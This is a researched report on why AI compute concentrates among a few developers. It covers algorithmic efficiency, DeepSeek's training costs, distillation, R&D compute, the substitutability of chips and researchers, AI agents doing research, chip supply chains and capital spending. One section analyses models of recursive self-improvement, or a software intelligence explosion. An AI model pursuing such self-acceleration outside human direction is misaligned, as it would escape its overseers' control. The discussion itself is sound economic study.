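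In the billion-dollar example, costs fall 100-fold in 1.8 years. A leader that still spends $1 billion at that point gets what would have cost $100 billion at the start. Leaders are also spending more each year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing three- to fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If spending on training runs grew as fast, the leader's budget would rise 7- to 12-fold over those 1.8 years. The company with $10 million would go from a hundredth of the leader's budget to about a thousandth.

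This model is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues do not estimate how steep the curves are. They begin by assuming that everyone has the same methods, which overstates what small developers can do, since leaders often have better ones, as they go on to note. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They also begin by assuming that people can use only the models they train themselves. This understates what small developers can do, because they can rent access to a leader's model or download one with released weights.

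The performance effect also weakens when performance approaches a ceiling. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy at reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and having more compute than others has brought little advantage since then. Diminishing returns can also weaken the effect without any ceiling. In the scaling-law example from the previous section, a developer has a reducible loss of 0.155 and a rival with ten times the compute has 0.104. If better methods make everyone's compute worth 100 times as much, the losses fall to 0.069 and 0.046. The ratio is unchanged, but the difference shrinks from 0.051 to 0.023.

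A smaller difference in loss may or may not mean a smaller difference in usefulness, depending on the task. It probably does for a content filter. But in trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slight edge can be worth as much as a large one.

### Gains that grow with scale

Small developers may also gain less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. Ho and colleagues' rate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They compared hundreds of historical models to get this figure, a method that doesn't identify which inventions were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised November 2026).

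Researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the gains overlap.

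For inventions that were hard to test this way, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies: about 2-fold for models that use only some of their weights on each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together, the gains come to 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold. Reaching 22,000 would take another factor of 290.

Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing factor comes from scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's correction to the balance of model size and data multiplies that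 reduction by 3.7, and the remaining inventions multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

This is a long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope would change the answer a great deal. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, which at 20 tokens per weight takes about 10^17 FLOP to train, and the curves are extended to roughly 100,000 times that much compute. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000, but that estimate may be too high, by about a factor of ten according to an argument by Whitfill (2025) that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

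A participant in the forum thread *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objected that DeepMind's Gopher matched the open models Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, although its published description included no algorithm that would obviously explain this. If that is right, data or unpublished know-how may matter more than the study allows for. The reply was that the study covers only inventions up to the first half of 2023, which answers objections based on newer models but not this one.

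Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from new algorithms than those with little compute. At 10^16 FLOP, they find that a decade of better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in the same time. But a single H100 can do 10^16 FLOP in about 25 seconds, and even 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about a year. Any company whose business is training language models is well past the scale at which transformers become advantageous.

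The finding matters to a company like that in two other ways. First, a transformer turns extra compute into lower loss more efficiently than an LSTM does, so its adoption made any lead in compute worth more. The scaling laws in the previous section already include this effect, because they describe transformers. Second, a method that looks unimpressive in small experiments may work very well at large scale, and a developer without much compute can't find out which methods those are. It can copy them once somebody publishes them, but the leading developers publish much less than they used to.

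### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a difficult case for the view that compute decides who can compete. In December 2024 it released V3, a model not far behind the best American ones, and reported in its technical report that training had cost $5.576 million. Grok 4, released seven months later, cost an estimated $490 million to train.

DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The total covers V3's pretraining, an extra stage that taught it to handle longer texts, and its post-training. It leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data, as the technical report states. It also leaves out salaries and whatever DeepSeek paid for its cluster. So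 $5.6 million is roughly what someone who already knew exactly what to do would have paid to repeat the final run.

The number is believable as the price of a final run. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 2.788 million chip-hours, or 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is a third of an H100's listed 16-bit speed, an unremarkable rate. V3 used a sixth as much compute as GPT-4 had used 21 months earlier. Algorithmic progress of 2.83-fold a year would alone have produced about that saving, so a model as good as GPT-4 was to be expected at around this price. V3 was somewhat better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but not by a large margin.

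DeepSeek's later models are harder to explain. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) scored 146.5 and Grok 4 (July 2025) scored 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP compared with 4.2 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 by Moonshot, another Chinese company, scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 six months earlier with perhaps eleven times as much compute.

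The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the index has an error range of several points. Still, a compute requirement that falls 13-fold a year falls less than 3-fold in five months. The rest of the 120-fold difference must come from waste in Grok 4's training, from DeepSeek's ingenuity, or from help that DeepSeek's compute total doesn't include.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as American models from two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5:

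| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (three tests) | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| PhD-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Translating programs between programming languages | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

This looks like the ceilings Pilz and colleagues describe. Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics tests, so the leader has almost no room to show an advantage. The gap is wide on harder tasks. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. But V4 Pro is good value, as it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

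### How many months behind

The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so open-weight models and Chinese models lag behind the frontier by nearly the same amount. The size of the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, have each published several estimates. The GLM models below come from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

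| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, many benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
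| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

The lag has not clearly grown or shrunk. Epoch AI's overall figure has risen slightly from about three months in October 2025, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

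All of these measurements are rough. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, points out that the first model to pass a score has often been lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, luck will favour the closed models and make the lag look longer. Developers' own choice of tests makes it look shorter. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time, in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). DeepSeek's experience with CAISI is a reason to wait for independent tests.

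Even a lag of eight months is surprisingly short. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If followers had to wait for costs to fall tenfold, they would be 11 months behind if costs fell 13-fold a year and 20 months behind if they fell 4-fold. The actual lag may be shorter partly because total spending is a poor measure of what goes into any one model, and followers can also copy the leaders.

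SemiAnalysis describes the gap between the leading developer and the others as widening and narrowing in cycles. A leading developer makes an advance, such as reasoning models, and pulls ahead. Other developers work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap until the next advance. Knowing that something works saves a follower a lot of compute, because it can skip the experiments that failed.

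### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its own model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a strong model (the teacher). A model trained with reinforcement learning may have to attempt a hard problem many times before it finds a good solution, but a student can learn directly from the teacher's solutions.

Generating a teacher's solutions takes very little compute. A teacher that uses 100 billion weights per token, at two operations per weight, would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP to write a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each. That is one fifty-thousandth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At GPT-5.4 mini's list price of $4.50 per million tokens, that much text would cost $45,000. Text from a stronger teacher would cost more, but still far less than training that teacher.

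DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its report on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It applied each method separately to a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam. Training it on R1's outputs instead took less compute, and it solved 72.6%.

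DeepSeek owned the teacher model in that experiment, so the result doesn't show how much Chinese developers have gained from American models. There is little public evidence on that. SemiAnalysis thinks distillation helps close each gap faster, and the critic of Gundlach and colleagues concedes that some of the apparent efficiency of R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models comes from distillation or data labelling, but neither estimates how much. V4 Pro's weaker results on unfamiliar tests are consistent with a student model that learned to imitate answers to familiar kinds of problem, but training with well-known benchmarks in mind would produce the same pattern.

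Distillation also has limits, because someone has to train the teacher first and a student that only imitates it will not get far past it. The teacher's owner can make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning or closing the accounts of customers who collect outputs in bulk. Where distillation works, the follower benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but the follower's total leaves that compute out, as it did for Minitron 4B.

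## Compute for research and for running models

The totals in the last two sections are for final training runs, which produce the weights a developer goes on to use. Those runs are a small part of what a frontier developer spends on compute. Most of the rest pays for research into what to train and for running trained models.

### Where OpenAI's compute went

In September 2024 OpenAI showed investors documents, later seen by journalists, that listed that year's spending as $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes that means two years, so OpenAI would have bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together, which gives $5 billion for research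 and development (R&D), or 74% of the total.

Only about $500 million of that $5 billion went on final runs, most of it on GPT-4.5. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for chip count, run length and hourly rent, that model's final run cost about $390 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI calls most of this "experiments", but it got the figure by subtraction, so the word covers anything that wasn't a final run.

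By 2025 the division between R&D and inference was roughly even, as Epoch AI found. R&D spending nearly doubled, to a projected $9 billion out of $16.3 billion, and still lost share because inference grew about fourfold. (Neither year includes what Microsoft spends on running OpenAI's models in its own products.)

OpenAI isn't unusual in this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two Chinese developers from their share prospectuses. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million of R&D compute and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and without that model's family it would be 12.2%. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to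 debug.

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit the expectation. The question is still open because the evidence covers only three companies and has wide error ranges.

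### Why small tests aren't enough

Researchers would need far less compute if they could test every idea on a tiny model. But some methods help only at large scale, as the last section explained, so a method that does worse than another on a small model can do better on a large one.

Suppose a small model has a reducible loss of 1.00 with the standard method and 1.05 with a new one, so the new method looks worse. If each tenfold increase in compute divides the standard method's loss by 1.4 and the new method's by 1.5, then at a thousand times the compute the standard method's loss is 0.36 and the new method's is 0.31, which makes the new method clearly better. A method can also look good in a small model and lose its advantage in a large one.

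Developers save compute by training models of several modest sizes and extrapolating the results to larger ones. But as the section on scaling laws showed, the error in such a forecast can be nearly as large as the effect of ten times the compute, so a promising idea still needs a test fairly near full scale. Even a test at a thousandth of Grok 4's total compute takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about two weeks on 1,000 H100s. The compute needed for a test at a fixed fraction of the frontier run also grows in proportion to that run.

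### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Better-chosen experiments can replace some of the brute force, so talent might stand in for compute. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here it is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. The usual formula is:

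F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort.
- K is research compute, and L is research labour.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.

At one extreme, σ is infinite and the formula becomes F = γK + (1−γ)L. Chips and researchers are then perfect substitutes, and a company can always swap one for the other at the same rate. At the other extreme, σ is 0 and F is whichever of K and L is smaller, in suitable units. Chips and researchers are then needed in fixed proportions, as with buses and drivers, where a company with ten buses gains nothing from an eleventh driver. Adding researchers to the same chips raises F only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1, and without limit if σ is 1 or more.

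*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ for AI research from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, the paper estimates headcount, average pay, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so how strongly companies shifted towards it should indicate the value of σ.

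The analysis has two versions. The first uses the raw amount of research compute. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute in the company's training runs, then multiplied by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, that constant is 1,000.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
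|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Chips and researchers look like strong substitutes when compute is measured in raw terms, but there is almost no substitution when it is measured in frontier-sized experiments. (The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity of substitution, σ, but the estimate of −0.10 for experiments is statistically indistinguishable from zero.) Chips got cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if chips can replace people. But models grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

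To see what is at stake, suppose a company multiplies its researchers and keeps the same chips. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort grows as follows:

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5-fold | 50.5-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No change | No change |

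By the same arithmetic, if σ is 2.58, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute can match the rival's research effort with 2.5 times as many researchers. If σ is 0.5 or less, it can't match the rival however many researchers it hires.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The 0.89 in the table is on the other side of the dividing line, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar. The bigger problem is that they had no data on research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But their training figures come from released models, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's other R&D that year cost nine times as much as the final training runs for those models. The error would cancel out of the comparison if it were constant, but it would affect the results if the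 true ratio of research to training compute changed.

That assumption weakens the frontier version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes, so the regression estimates how researchers substitute for a quantity assumed to be constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They also point out that if the raw version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, but it did. This is weak evidence against the raw version, because training compute is then on both sides of the equation. The frontier version more closely matches how developers test ideas, which is a better reason to take it seriously than the −0.10 result.

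### Models of research that speeds itself up

People are interested in σ mostly because of a debate about whether AI could speed up its own development without new chips. In this scenario, called a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is possible if σ is above 1 and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. A σ below 1 nearly rules it out, because additional AI researchers soon have too few chips for their experiments.

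Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat compute for training, for experiments and for inference as separate inputs, any of which can run short. They then ask how much each improvement in AI must add to research for progress to feed on itself with compute held constant. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency.
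- Raising efficiency 2.7-fold adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, after an improvement of about 16 points since early 2025. That works out to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also expect the return per point to rise. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower that return, but the calculation includes no estimate of this effect.

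They give an extreme example of how fixed compute could stop the process, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A passes T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that the biggest algorithmic gains came at large scale gives this some support. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because the field was moving toward larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different methods.

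*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "compute" to mean only the chips that run AI researchers, and holds their number fixed. Progress then has to both increase the share of research tasks that AI can do and get more work out of each chip. Both happened fast enough in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Work per chip was more likely to be the obstacle, because doubling the total research done to date raises it only about 2.1-fold, just above the minimum of 2.

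Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and says the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version concerns those shortages. If near-frontier experiments are essential, 49% is too high.

### Researchers that run on chips

In these models, the researchers themselves need compute, and since 2026 that has been partly true in practice. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do much of the work at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in its research organisation. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices. In November a follow-up post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day,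 according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

At $2,400 a day, a researcher's agents cost $600,000 over 250 working days. But OpenAI pays for the chips rather than the list price, and in 2024 its inference costs were about half its revenue. If that ratio still holds, the real cost is about $1,200 a day, enough to rent 25 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. Two thousand such researchers would need 50,000 H100s, or 3% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The true share is higher because a few heavy users pull the average well above the median. In July 2026, OpenAI also said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

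In October the agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

Mathematics shows what labour bought with compute can do when the work needs no experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, which settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents produced it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and they took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, or about 100 agent-years. A person working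 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, also with a lot of help from AI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes their dispute with OpenAI over credit. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, so the agents' 88 hours don't include the work of finding out that a solution was feasible.

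Writing the proof in a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took only another 17 hours. But to test an idea for training better models, somebody has to train a model with it, and the model has to be large if the idea matters only at large scale. A hundred agent-years of thinking about AI research would produce a long queue of experiments.

### Does this strengthen the bottleneck or move it?

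For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, automating AI research mostly moves the bottleneck from labour to experiments as labour gets cheaper. According to OpenAI, compute may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that a leading company with automated research would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

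Between developers, however, automation should make an advantage in compute worth more. Suppose a company gets ten times the chips and keeps the same human staff. By the formula above, its research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0, because nobody is free to use the new chips. If its researchers are AI agents, it can run ten times as many agents and ten times as many experiments. Its research effort then rises tenfold whatever σ is. (If it also makes its frontier training runs ten times as large, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, and much of the gain disappears.)

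That applies to full automation, which hasn't arrived. While human judgement is still scarce, a company can have chips that its staff don't use well, as SpaceXAI's record suggests.

Agents also give smaller companies labour they could never have hired. A company with 100 researchers could match OpenAI's median use of agents for about $60 million a year at list prices. However, it would be renting a released model, while OpenAI used an unreleased one to prove the Navier–Stokes result. It would also still have to obtain chips for its experiments.

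## Why few organisations can get large amounts of compute

A company with good researchers and plenty of AI agents still needs chips, and it can't order as many as it likes. Few manufacturers can make them, and the biggest customers reserve much of the output well in advance.

### From lithography machine to AI chip

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, other machines add or remove material along the pattern, and the factory repeats this for each layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it.

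TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. One stack of the latest kind transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge would transfer at most 0.13 terabytes a second, leaving the processor idle most of the time. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Nvidia and Google design their chips but pay other companies to do all of this manufacturing.

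Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for these steps, mostly for 2025, along with the concentration index. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when this index is above 1,800.

| Step | Largest share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
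| Making the most advanced processors | 92% (Taiwan) | None given |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest of three companies) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| AI chips | 86% (Nvidia) | At least 7,396 |
| Cloud services of all kinds | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |

The memory and packaging figures are consistent with the shares beside them. The leader of the three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) has 57%, so an index of 4,174 means the other two have about 22% and 21%. In packaging, TSMC's 90% share alone adds 90² = 8,100 to the index, and a single rival with the other 10% would add only 100.

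Two of the other shares are weaker evidence. Taiwan's 92% comes from a 2021 report and measures a country's share, so it can't be used to calculate an index for companies. Nvidia's 86% is based on unspecified analyst estimates. Such a figure can change a lot depending on whether it measures revenue or computing power, and whether it includes chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. The index beside it is 86 squared, which leaves out Nvidia's rivals.

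ASML's score is 10,000 because the market is defined to include only EUV machines. Chinese factories make fairly advanced chips with ASML's older machines, but those chips are slower and use more power than chips made with EUV.

Production of some raw materials is just as concentrated. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and existing streams of aluminium and zinc ore could yield five times current production if refineries installed equipment to recover it.

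Dylan Patel worked out how much compute this supply chain can produce, based on EUV machines, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from about March 2026. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells data and forecasts about the industry. His figures are often the only public ones, and outsiders usually can't check them.

- A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
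- Less advanced processors and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million passes.
- One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of finished compute costs about $50 billion.

Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of ASML's EUV machines, enough to make 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if used for nothing else. The world is adding only about 30 gigawatts in 2026, so ASML is probably not the main limit yet. Patel thinks the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027 is space in chip factories, and that ASML's output will become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029. ASML makes about 70 of the machines a year, and he expects it to make just over 100 in 2030.

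Compute ends up with a few buyers partly because of how manufacturers share out scarce capacity. A monopoly in lithography wouldn't by itself cause this, since it could in principle supply thousands of equal buyers. According to Patel, TSMC favours customers who commit early to orders they can't cancel, and Nvidia did so well before Google and Amazon. Nvidia may have around 70% of TSMC's capacity for the current generation of AI chips in 2027. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer only another 5–10% for 2026. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data and admits it is his interpretation. If he's right, even Google, one of the world's richest companies, couldn't get enough chips at short notice.

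### One training bill, few or many customers

A developer pays to create a model once, however many people use it. If F is that fixed cost, N the number of customers and v the cost of serving each one, the average cost per customer is F/N + v. A developer with more customers therefore has a lower average cost.

Anthropic's Mythos gives a realistic value for F. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from summer 2026, Patel estimated that pretraining Mythos used under 200 megawatts of compute for about two months. At $12 million per megawatt per year, that costs at most $400 million (200 × 12 ÷ 6), about the same as GPT-4.5's final run. Final runs accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, the compute to develop such a model would cost $4 billion.

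Now suppose that customers pay $240 a year and that serving each one costs $120. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Customers | Development cost per customer | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $4,000 | −$3.9 billion |
| 10 million | $400 | −$2.8 billion |
| 33 million | $120 | About zero |
| 100 million | $40 | +$8 billion |

The developer with 100 million customers could spend $12 billion on its next model and still break even. The one with 10 million could spend only $1.2 billion, so it would probably end up with a worse model and lose customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the same cycle, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for the next round of infrastructure. It reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

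The cycle is weaker for a developer that doesn't aim for the frontier. DeepSeek V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, which 47,000 customers would cover at the same margin, although DeepSeek couldn't charge as much for a weaker model. A company that can't afford the fixed costs of frontier training can therefore still run an AI business. Inference costs are different because they grow with the number of customers.

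### Paying before the chips earn anything

Somebody has to pay for a data centre long before it brings in any money. The companies best able to do this are the hyperscalers, the five US companies with the largest data-centre fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. As of late October 2026, their capital spending plans for the year were as follows, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, which leaves out Oracle:

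| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At $50 billion per gigawatt, their total for the year would buy almost 15 gigawatts of compute, but some of it pays for buildings that will open in 2027 and deposits on gas turbines that will arrive in 2028 and 2029. A company that can afford to buy turbines two or three years early will have power while others are still waiting.

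Patel says that even these companies now spend all the cash they generate and borrow money as well. SemiAnalysis expects about $11 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, with around $5 trillion of it borrowed.

Developers that can't build their own data centres have to rent, which also requires credit. A typical cloud company signs a customer to a contract for several years before it builds, then uses that contract to borrow the money for construction. Compute therefore goes to customers whom lenders trust to pay. According to Patel, for about four months suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI because they doubted that it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised more money.

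Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how much spending a leading developer has to commit to. In an October version, Anthropic planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute and described plans for its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In early November, it disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so the $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times what it would spend in a year at that rate.

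Anthropic may not have to pay everything it has committed to. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total, nearly a quarter, depended on conditions or came with a right to cancel. The rest is still an enormous risk because, as Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out, customers can leave at any time.

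Patel says that Anthropic used to deliberately buy less compute than it could have, because it feared going bankrupt if revenue fell short. Then demand grew faster than expected, and the company had to look for chips at the last minute and pay more. A developer has to guess its revenue years ahead, and a wrong guess in either direction is expensive.

### Outbidding everyone else

When compute is scarce, it tends to go to whoever can earn the most with it. Patel puts the usual price at $10–15 million per megawatt per year. That agrees with ordinary rents, since a megawatt powers about 690 H100s, which at $2 an hour each cost 690 × 8,760 × $2 = $12.1 million a year.

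He says Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt. A small company that runs a free open-weight model might earn, to use an invented figure, $18 million per megawatt. Both can make money at today's price of compute. If the price rose to $25 million per megawatt, the small company would have to drop out, while Anthropic would still earn twice what it paid.

The leader also has more to reinvest. Suppose each company rents 100 megawatts at $12 million per megawatt and uses all of it to serve customers:

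| | Leader | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Cost of compute | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Left over | $3.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Extra compute this can rent | 317 megawatts | 50 megawatts |

The leader can use its extra 317 megawatts for research and training, which should help keep its model ahead. (Salaries and other costs would reduce both figures.)

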